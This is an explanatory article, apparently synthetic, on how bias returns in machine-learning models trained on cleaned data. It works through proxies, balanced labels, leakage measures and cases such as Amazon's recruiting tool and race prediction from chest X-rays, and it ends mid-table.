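# How bias returns in AI systems trained on cleaned data

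## What it means to clean training data, and for a bias to come back

Machine-learning models learn to make predictions, write text or draw images from a large collection of examples, called training data. When those examples carry a prejudice, the model tends to reproduce it. Developers therefore often change the data before training. They may delete the entry for sex or race, or add examples from a group that is underrepresented in the dataset. Here, data cleaning means any change to training data meant to remove bias concerning protected attributes. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define a protected attribute as the shared identity trait that determines which social group a person belongs to, and list age, disability, race, religion and sex among their examples.

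Bias can come back after cleaning through the data that the developer left in place, the learning algorithm, or an older model that the new one builds on. A system can also acquire a bias after its release. Cleaning can still help, and in some experiments it removed most of a measured gap. The practical question is usually how much of the gap remains and what produces it.

### How a model learns from examples

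A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm feeds the model an example, compares the output with the answer recorded in the data, called the label, and computes a penalty, called the loss, that grows with the error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats these steps over the whole dataset. In symbols, the goal of training is to find the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the input, y the label and J the loss.

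That expression has no term for fairness. The procedure reinforces any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not the developer would approve. Because the loss is an average, a small group has little weight in it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the training sample mirrors the population exactly.

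Developers train large models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a corpus that Gallegos and colleagues define as hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as sorting job applications. Developers of chat assistants also use post-training, which teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions and keep to stated values. The stages matter for cleaning because a developer often controls only one of them. For example, a firm that buys a language model and fine-tunes it on 10,000 carefully balanced CVs has cleaned a very small part of the model's training data.

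### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose a hiring model selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the group gap is 15 percentage points. Gallegos and colleagues write the general condition as |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, meaning that the chosen statistic M may differ by no more than a tolerance ε between any two groups G and G′. Someone has to choose both M and ε, because the mathematics does not determine them.

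If M is an error rate, the same model can have a different gap. Suppose 50 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified, and the model rejects 5 of the qualified men and 15 of the qualified women. It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, so the error gap is 20 points. Closing the selection gap does not automatically close the error gap, and fairness measures can even conflict.

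Text and image generators can stereotype people even though they often aren't used to select anyone. A model might nearly always write nurses as women and engineers as men. Researchers measure such associations by counting words in generated text, or by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. People can also disagree about what an unbiased system should produce. Suresh and Guttag note that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that share but might still reinforce a stereotype.

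### The cleaning operations and what each one guarantees

Each operation secures some property of the dataset. The property is usually narrower than the name of the operation suggests.

| Operation | What the developer does | What then holds of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | Removes the field for sex or race, or explicit group words from text | The attribute no longer appears in explicit form |
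| Balance the groups | Collects, duplicates, drops or reweights examples | The recorded groups have equal numbers or equal weight, overall or within each label |
| Relabel | Changes recorded answers that seem to reflect prejudice | The labels satisfy a chosen rule, such as equal rates of positive labels |
| Filter | Removes examples that a word list or a classifier flags | No remaining example triggers that filter |
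| Swap or rewrite | Exchanges group terms, or adds copies with the terms exchanged | The listed terms appear in matching contexts, as far as the swapping extends |
| Write by hand | Composes new examples to a specification | The examples meet whatever the writers thought to check |

Swapping is called counterfactual data augmentation. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing some instances of "Men are excellent programmers" with "Women are excellent programmers". Swapping, adding examples for underrepresented groups and filtering are all still in ordinary use, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists them among the data-side remedies for language models. It also describes a framework in which a language model generates the new material and automatic metrics screen it, so the cleaning involves a second model.

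Whether a cleaning operation works depends on why the gap arose. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He copies her method, and his dataset would also pass a test for equal numbers, but the model still rates few women as suitable. His labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and the new examples from those assessors contain the same prejudice.

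### Why a data audit and a model audit can disagree

A data audit tests the dataset before training, while a model audit tests how the trained model behaves. There is more than one reason an auditor can find nothing wrong with the data and then find a large gap in the model's behavior.

A data audit covers only the properties that somebody thought to list. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example that involves no machine learning. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and those whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. A check of the class lists for a race field would have found none, but the surname was a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The 2000 US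 census shows a similar pattern, with surnames beginning with X, Y or Z belonging to 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.75% of white people. Stinson notes that "fixing" the school dataset would have meant giving people new names.

The model can also add bias that inspecting the data would not reveal. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, and recorded how well each told apart every pair of categories. They then tested whether the distance between the average images of two categories, which depends only on the photographs, predicted which pairs the classifiers would confuse. It explained about 6% of the variation (R² = 0.058). This is a crude measure, and a better one might predict more. But the ranking of hard pairs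 also varied from one classifier to another, and a test of the data alone cannot account for differences between models.

A dataset can also fail its audit while the model trained on it passes, if the developer corrects for the imbalance during training or adjusts the model's outputs afterwards.

### Leftover bias and new bias

A bias can "come back" in two senses. Often the cleaning never fully removed it, as when a developer deletes race from the data but leaves surnames, which the model then uses. In other cases the bias is new, because a later step created or enlarged a gap beyond what the cleaned data contained. Further cleaning may remove a leftover bias, but it may not help with one that the training procedure introduces.

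One way to tell them apart is to hold the data fixed and change something else. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) does this by pruning an image classifier, deleting 95% of its parameters to make it smaller. Overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%, a loss a developer might accept. The false-positive rate for men rose by 49.54% in relative terms, from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The absolute rise is small, but the data had not changed, so the pruning must account for it. The data still played a part, since the damage fell mostly on attributes that were rare in the training set.

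Real cases are harder to sort. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in a 1996 paper that Stinson discusses, divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing bias, which predates the system, technical bias, which comes from its design, and emergent bias, which appears in use. Stinson applies these categories to Street Bump, a phone app that reported bumps in the road so that a city could plan repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so sent more reports, a bias that could count as any of the three. Stinson prefers to ask where in the system a bias is located, and treats blame as a separate question.

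Sorted by location, returning bias has five sources:

- The data that remain can still carry the old pattern, through proxies or through labels that record prejudiced judgments.
- The cleaning itself can shift the dataset, for instance when a filter for offensive language removes more text about one group than about another.
- The learner, meaning the training algorithm and the design choices around it, can serve groups unequally, partly because of its inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.
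- Another model can pass a bias on, as the pre-trained starting point or as the writer of training examples.
- Experience in use can produce one, when the users differ from the people in the training data or when, as Suresh and Guttag describe, a model's decisions alter the world from which developers collect the next dataset.

### The dispute over whether bias is a data problem

Researchers disagree about how much of this the data explain. The best-known argument was on Twitter in June 2020, about PULSE, a tool from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one. PULSE searches the possible outputs of a pre-trained face generator for a face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred input. A user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face.

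*Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, The Gradient, 2020) reproduces the messages that followed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

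The next day LeCun narrowed his slogan by listing five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. He held that data had become the primary cause because modern networks learn their own features, which engineers once designed by hand, and that data was clearly the cause in PULSE's case. He preferred to correct the bias by equalising how often each category appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this, too, is an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell worried about responsibility, since a designer who blames the dataset has less reason to examine the assumptions in the algorithm.

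Gebru's objection went beyond algorithms. In a tutorial that VentureBeat (2020) quoted that week, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and urged engineers to look at how their technology marginalises people. So she and LeCun were partly arguing about different things. Synced (2020) reported that on 25 June LeCun said he was sorry that the way he had communicated had become the story, and that Gebru replied that apologising in this way was not owning up to the problem.

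Experiments can test the technical part of the dispute. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then had PULSE use it to sharpen blurred pictures of both. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, and 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they reversed the training proportions, the errors reversed too, much as LeCun would have predicted.

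But their explanation gives the algorithm a share of the blame. Suppose a blurred picture looks as cat-like as blurred pictures ever do, and that such a picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it shows a dog is still

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A method that always picks the likelier answer will therefore produce a dog every time, and cats fall from 20% of the data to none of the output. This is called bias amplification, which means that the model's output is more skewed than its training data. Balanced data would fix this particular case, because replacing both 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 lowers the probability of a dog to 1/3. A different algorithm would also fix it, at least in part. Jalal and colleagues kept the generator but replaced PULSE with Posterior Sampling, which picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.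 It got similar numbers of cats and dogs wrong, 70 and 59, but these were 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs.

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing LeCun's remedy on faces. The researchers trained five methods twice, once on a set that was more than 80% white and once on a set balanced across seven racial categories. They scored each method on how evenly it preserved race across groups, with zero meaning equally well for every group. Every method scored better with the balanced set, with PULSE going from 0.34 to 0.12 and DDRM from 0.70 to 0.05, though that set was also about four times as large, which may account for some of the gain. All five still failed a statistical test of equal treatment. When the researchers used images too blurred to contain any sign of race, PULSE trained on the balanced set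 produced no white faces and almost exclusively faces that a classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino, a new skew that was not in the dataset.

Results like these support Sara Hooker's argument in her 2021 essay *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*. She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argues that some design choices are better than others, and that changing the design can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. Data fixes also have two requirements that few developers meet. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, a later article on AI ethics, Hooker points out that the developer must know in advance which attributes lead to harm and must have reliable labels for them throughout the dataset.

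The face experiment partly supports Hooker. Posterior Sampling scored 0.05 after training on the mostly white set, as good as DDRM's score with balanced data, although its pictures tended to be blurry. But on images with no sign of race, it returned almost only white faces until Laszkiewicz and colleagues balanced its training set. The better algorithm made fuller use of the evidence in the picture, but its output followed the training data when there was none.

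## Remaining features that reveal a deleted attribute

In the face experiments, the researchers could blur a picture until nothing in it indicated race. Deleting the sex field from a table of job applicants usually achieves much less, because the applicants' schools, hobbies and past jobs remain, and many of these differ between men and women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls the idea that deletion is enough "fairness through unawareness" and attributes its failure to redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting a protected attribute from the other features.

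Companies were already using such features in 2010. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a newspaper report about a tracking network that estimated a website visitor's income and recorded where she shopped and whether she rented children's videos. The network assigned each visitor to one of 66 market segments, and Capital One used the segment to decide which credit cards to show her. The worry was that this could steer minority visitors towards worse offers, even if nobody had entered their race.

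### A hiring example

Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women applied to a firm, which hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A developer deletes sex from the records and trains a model on the firm's decisions. One feature of the CVs remains, Z, which might be membership of a certain club. It appears on 80% of the women's CVs and 10% of the men's. Assume that the recruiters ignored Z, so within each sex, applicants with and without it had the same chance of being hired.

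When Z is the only input, the model's best prediction for an applicant is the past hiring rate among people with the same value of Z.

| | Women | Men | Hired in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Z | 400 | 50 | 120 + 25 = 145 | 145/450 = 32.2% |
| Without Z | 100 | 450 | 30 + 225 = 255 | 255/550 = 46.4% |

Z never affected anybody's chances, but people with Z now get lower scores because most of them are women. The mean score for women is 0.8 × 145/450 + 0.2 × 255/550 = 35.1%. For men it is 0.1 × 145/450 + 0.9 × 255/550 = 44.9%. Deleting sex from the data has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.9.

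The size of the remaining gap follows a simple rule. Let S be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let p(Z) be the share of women among people with a given value of Z, which is 0.889 with Z and 0.182 without it. Because past hiring depended on sex alone, the score is

score(Z) = 0.5 − 0.2 × p(Z).

In effect, the model estimates the probability that the applicant is a woman and deducts 20 points times that probability. The average of p(Z) is 0.7475 among the women and 0.2525 among the men, a difference of 0.495. This difference always equals Var(p(Z)) / Var(S), the share of the variance in sex that Z explains. (The difference between the two averages is Cov(p(Z), S) / Var(S), and the covariance equals Var(p(Z)) because p(Z) is itself the average of S at each value of Z.) So

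remaining gap = old gap × share of variance explained = 20 × 0.495 = 9.9 points.

The same rule holds if Z is a set of features. The gap disappears if they explain none of the variance in sex, and the full 20-point gap returns if they identify sex perfectly.

Turning scores into decisions can make the gap much larger than it was under the original recruiters, an effect called bias amplification. If the firm accepts everyone in the higher-scoring cell, it takes the 550 people without Z, who include 90% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 70 points. The firm also accepts more people than before, but this isn't the main reason for the increase. If it drew its old total of 400 at random from the 550, the gap would still be about 51 points. Deleting the attribute did help a little, since a model with access to sex would have given every man a higher score than every woman, and the same rule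 would have accepted all the men and no women.

### Why weak proxies add up

Few features reveal as much as Z. For example, a feature that appears on 60% of women's CVs and 40% of men's explains 4% of the variance in sex and would restore only 0.8 points of the gap. An auditor who checked features one at a time might therefore reasonably leave it in the data.

But a CV can contain many such features. By Bayes' rule, each one that is present multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by 1.5, and each one that is absent divides them by 1.5. An applicant with 15 of 25 features has five more present than absent, so the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The table applies the hiring rule to different numbers of these features, assuming that they are independent of one another among women and among men.

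| Number of weak features | Sex guessed correctly | Variance in sex explained | Gap restored, out of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.040 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.558 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.935 | 18.7 |

Real features overlap, so evidence about the deleted attribute usually builds up more slowly than it would if they were independent. A proxy can still appear without anyone designing it. If the labels are biased, a small negative weight on each feature associated with the attribute lowers the average loss, so training tends to produce those weights.

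In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. They trained models to predict recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The groups barely differed on any of these measurements; the typical heart rate, for example, was 87 for Black patients and 84 for white patients. But the best model reached an AUC of 0.74, which means that, given one random patient from each group, it could tell which was which 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

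The four signs did not contribute equally. When Velichkovska and colleagues left out blood pressure, the AUC was still 0.72 with oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin, but 0.60 with readings from a line in the artery. Skin colour affects pulse oximeter readings, so much of this proxy probably came from the measuring instrument.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case from industry is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

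By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms. According to one source, however, the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. The models used 50,000 terms, so there could have been hundreds of similar verbs.

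The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it gives no figure for the gap before or after the edit, and Dastin's sources said only that the models might still find another discriminatory way to sort people. Bias was also only one of the project's problems. The models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

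A developer can check for this problem before building a hiring model by training a classifier to guess the deleted attribute from the cleaned CVs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applies this check to German, where most job titles indicate the holder's gender. A language model writes CVs under names that suggest different genders and ethnicities. The researchers then anonymise the CVs, make the wording gender-neutral, and train a simple classifier on word frequencies to recover gender and ethnicity. If the classifier does better than chance, the cleaned text still contains proxies.

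### Race in medical images

A developer can list the words to delete from a CV, but nobody knows which part of a medical image to remove to hide a patient's race. Radiologists widely believed they could not tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to do it, using patients' self-reported race as the label and three chest X-ray collections covering about 209,000 patients. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on a collection they had not been trained on. Classifiers trained on other scans reached an AUC of up to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

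Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible proxies for race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, from diagnoses at most 0.61, and from breast density 0.54. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. Equalising the distribution of diseases in the training set lowered the image model's AUC to 0.75, still far above guessing.

Cropping and filtering the images did not isolate the racial signal either. In most cases, classifiers were almost as accurate with only a ninth of the image. They also performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that removing racial information to make a model "colorblind" might be impossible in medical imaging. They had not ruled out that the signal was a combination of many small differences, which would fit the way weak proxies add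 up.

The result does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports similar tests on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers attributed the partial success at predicting race to known differences between the patient groups. Whether deletion is feasible therefore has to be tested for each kind of data. Photographs are difficult because even a balanced set can contain correlations that nobody labelled.

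### Whether a model uses what it can recover

A model whose internal numbers reveal race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. In the hiring example, inferring sex helped the model match the biased labels. If the firm had hired 40% of each group, Z would have predicted sex just as well, but the labels would not have led the model to penalise Z.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found signs that diagnostic models use information about a patient's age, race or sex. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one Boston hospital. To measure how much of this information each model encoded, they froze its representation, the list of numbers it uses to encode an image, and trained a new final layer to predict age, race or sex from it. Models that encoded more tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed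 diagnoses. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise scans with no disease, and 0.71 for race when the task was to find fluid around the lungs. Some third property of the models could explain these correlations. But training methods designed to correct for the patient's group did narrow the gaps at the same hospital, though not reliably at others.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested removal more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They removed from the representations of six pre-trained image models everything that a linear formula could use to predict race. Before the removal, a classifier could predict race with an average AUC of 0.83, yet the AUC for diagnosing disease fell by only 0.0015. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow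 the racial gap in diagnostic AUC, which averaged 0.069.

That gap may be a poor test, however. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 models on the same collection of X-rays and found a median racial gap in AUC of 0.060. They calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046, and the gap was not statistically significant in any model. The gap in false alarms, by contrast, was significant in 107 models, with a median of about 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy scans in the worst-affected group than in the least affected.

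Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the linearly readable information about sex, race and age from the representations of pre-trained image models, then trained new diagnostic classifiers on what remained. They measured how often the classifiers called sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 points to 5.4. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. Diagnostic AUC dropped by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

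The difference between the two models fits the rule from the hiring example. After the erasure, a nonlinear classifier could still predict age with an AUC of 0.69 from RAD-DINO but only 0.56 from BiomedCLIP. It could also predict sex from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.994. Two models are too few to establish a relationship, but they suggest that even an incomplete deletion can be worthwhile. The evidence on race is less clear. The gap between Black and white patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, which could be due to chance, and hardly changed with RAD-DINO.

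Deleting words did much less in a study by Lotfinia and colleagues, who trained image models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports after removing 14 words for sex and race and every age written in digits. The racial gap in false alarms was still significant in 25 of 26 diagnostic models, with a median of 9.2 points. The median was 10.2 points when they instead added each patient's race, sex and age band to the reports, and 9.3 points with an image model that had random parameters and had learned from no reports. The wording of the reports therefore explains little of this gap. The pattern looks more like the last step of the hiring example, where the groups' scores differed somewhat and a single cut-off turned that difference into unequal decisions.

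### What is lost when every proxy goes

To eliminate the remaining gap in the hiring example, the developer would have to delete every feature that helps predict sex, but some of those features also help predict who can do the job. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied this trade-off with 709,000 CVs from IT firms. They trained models to predict each applicant's self-reported gender from the text, then removed the most revealing words step by step. This removed much of the gendered information, but after a certain point a screening model trained on the remaining text began to perform worse.

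A single item can reveal a deleted attribute and also be relevant to the task. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tests language models on anonymised CVs that still contain languages and hobbies, notes that "Robotics Club" may reveal something about an applicant's background and also suggest technical interest. The conflict is sharper in medicine, because doctors need blood pressure in an intensive-care record even if it reveals a deleted attribute. When Kim and colleagues removed linear information about age and two heart conditions from their image models, diagnostic AUC fell by 0.026, far more than when they removed information about race, and the gaps between age groups and between the sexes did not narrow.

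Some proxies can be removed without reducing a model's performance. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical employer whose algorithm predicts how much each applicant will add to profit. If the algorithm uses the applicant's undergraduate major, it recommends 60 men and 40 women. Without the major, it recommends 50 of each, and the projected profit is $20 million either way. Under American discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that the business needs it, which would be hard to show here. A real employer could run the same comparison by training the model with and without each suspect feature and recording both the accuracy and the gap between groups.

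### When hiding the attribute hurts the group

Deleting a protected attribute can also harm the people the deletion was meant to protect. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, an interactive demonstration from 2020, shows this with simulated college admissions data. A model predicts students' college grades from an interviewer's rating. The interviewer is accurate except for a prejudice against applicants from poorer households, while the grades do not depend on income.

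Suppose the interviewer takes one point off every poorer applicant's grade. If a poorer and a richer applicant both receive a 6, the poorer one's true ability is 7 and the richer one's is 6. A model without income data has to predict the same grade for both, so it underestimates the poorer applicant and overestimates the richer one. Given household income, the model can learn to add the point back, which makes its predictions fairer and more accurate.

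The same demonstration includes the opposite case, in which a sexist college culture has lowered women's grades. The labels are biased, so telling the model each student's gender would make it easier to reproduce the prejudice. Leaving gender out may not prevent this, since proxies for it remain. Including the attribute can therefore correct prejudice that distorted the inputs if the recorded outcomes are sound, but it restores the full gap if prejudice distorted the outcomes. It is often impossible to tell from the dataset alone which case applies, since job-performance ratings, for example, may be as prejudiced as the hiring decisions were.

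Dwork and colleagues describe another way in which ignoring group membership does harm. Suppose the most talented students in a minority group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but knows only the majority's habits will recruit from finance. It may hire the same proportion of both groups, and so pass a test of selection rates, but it will pick the weaker minority candidates and overlook the strongest. This happens because the same degree indicates different levels of talent in the two groups.

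Dwork and colleagues instead propose requiring a system to treat similar people similarly, according to a measure of similarity designed for the task. Such a measure could count the minority's best engineers as similar to the majority's best financiers, but only if its designer knows about the two cultures. They acknowledge that obtaining this measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

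Deleting race from a dataset also prevents auditors from comparing a model's error rates for Black patients with its error rates for other patients. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that medical imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible. A developer can keep that field for testing without giving it to the model as an input.

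## Balanced labels and the correlations nobody labelled

A developer who keeps the protected attribute can use it to balance the dataset, for example by dropping photographs until every label has as many men as women. An audit will then find no link between gender and the labels. But the labels describe only a small part of each photograph, and the men's and women's pictures may still differ in ways the labels don't record. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women cooking can therefore predict cooking more often for women.

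### A cooking example

Suppose a developer has 400 photographs and wants a model to recognise cooking. Some of them include a child, which nobody has labelled.

| | Photographs | With a child | Without a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Children appear in 140 of the 200 cooking photographs and in only 40 of the 200 others, so a model could learn the rule "child means cooking". The rule is right for 140 photographs with a child and 160 without, which makes it 75% accurate. But it predicts cooking for 110 of the 200 women (55%) and 70 of the 200 men (35%), a gap of 20 percentage points, even though women and men are labelled as cooking equally often.

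Unlike the proxy in the hiring example, which helped the model to reproduce biased labels, the child helps the model to recognise cooking, and the gap is a side effect. It arises because children appear more often with women than with men, both in the cooking photographs and in the others. If 70 of the photographs in each cooking row and 20 in each of the other rows had a child, the rule would still be 75% accurate, but it would predict cooking for 45% of both sexes. Balancing the labels ensures that half the people cooking are women, but in the table women make up 57% of the people cooking with a child.

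The model's errors limit how large such a gap can be. A model that classified every photograph correctly would return the balanced labels. If a model misclassifies a share e of the photographs, the gap can be at most 2e, which happens when every error either labels a woman as a cook or fails to label a man as one. The child rule has an error rate of 25%, so its gap could have been as large as 50 percentage points. A more accurate model that also recognised pans and stoves would have a smaller maximum gap.

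### How leakage is measured

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, looked for this effect in real photographs. They measured leakage, which is how accurately a protected attribute can be predicted from labels or from a model's outputs. To do so they trained a second neural network, called the attacker, which never receives the photograph. It receives only the list of labels and guesses whether the person is a man or a woman. Its share of correct guesses on new examples is the dataset leakage:

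λ_D = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(Yᵢ) = gᵢ]

Here |D| is the number of examples, Yᵢ the labels of example i, gᵢ the person's gender and f the attacker. The term in brackets is 1 if the attacker guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. Model leakage, λ_M, has the same formula, but a new attacker receives the model's outputs instead of the true labels. Wang and colleagues tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%.

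In the cooking example, the true labels leak nothing about gender, so an attacker using them would guess correctly 50% of the time. If the attacker had the child rule's predictions instead, it could guess "woman" whenever the rule predicts cooking and "man" otherwise. It would be right about 110 women and 130 men, or 60% of the people.

Comparing the two numbers directly would be unfair, because a model makes mistakes and even random mistakes hide some of the information in the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model, and measured the dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference at the same performance level a:

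Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

For the child rule, flipping a quarter of the labels at random leaves the dataset leakage at 50%, so the amplification is 10 points.

### The results for COCO and imSitu

The photographs came from two standard collections. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu contains people performing activities, with one activity label per picture. Wang and colleagues took each person's gender from COCO's captions and imSitu's annotations of who was performing the activity. They then trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to recognise the objects or activities.

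To balance the data, they removed pictures until neither gender appeared with any label more than α times as often as the other. Full balance means α = 1. In COCO, where one picture can have several labels, the lowest α they reached was 1.08.

| Training set | Images | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's performance | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.93 points |
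| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.37 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.47 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.63 points |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels, but amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled features correlated with gender, such as children in cooking scenes. Balancing still reduced model leakage by 7 points in COCO and 2 points in imSitu.

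Balancing also removed 73% of COCO's training images, and the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 53.8 to 42.9 out of 100. This complicates the comparison, because the balanced model had less data to learn from and made more errors, which leaves more room for a gap.

The measure may account for part of the amplification. The attacker received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and a very high score for "handbag" may reveal more about gender than a plain "yes". Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, trained nine image classifiers on a balanced version of imSitu and found leakage amplification close to zero. They attribute this to the leakage measure, because it ranked the models differently from a separate test of their sensitivity to gender. Their own measure matched that test's ranking, but its largest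 value was only 0.0034 on a scale that goes up to 1. The 20 points that Wang and colleagues found in imSitu may therefore not hold for other models and attackers.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a change to the training procedure. They added a critic, a small network that tries to predict gender from the classifier's representation of the picture, and rewarded the classifier for making the critic fail. The classifier's loss became

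task loss − λ × critic's loss,

where λ sets how much weight the critic gets. On the original COCO data, amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57 points and the F1 score from 53.8 to 52.5. In imSitu, amplification fell from 20.47 to 6.63 and the F1 score from 40.1 to 37.9. Covering each person in COCO with a black box achieved a similar reduction, to 5.29 points, but at a much higher cost, with an F1 score of 41.8. The lowest amplification, 2.51 points in COCO and 4.64 in imSitu, came from using the critic on balanced data, though the F1 scores were then only 39.0 and 30.4.

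### Gender cues throughout the picture

The black boxes left so much leakage because the surroundings also differ between pictures of men and women. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for these differences by training classifiers to predict gender from COCO pictures stripped of almost everything except one kind of information. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that a classifier was only guessing.

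| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.934 |
| Only the list of labelled objects | 0.754 |
| The person's silhouette, in white on black | 0.748 |
| The background, with a box covering the person | 0.708 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 0.580 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 0.580 |

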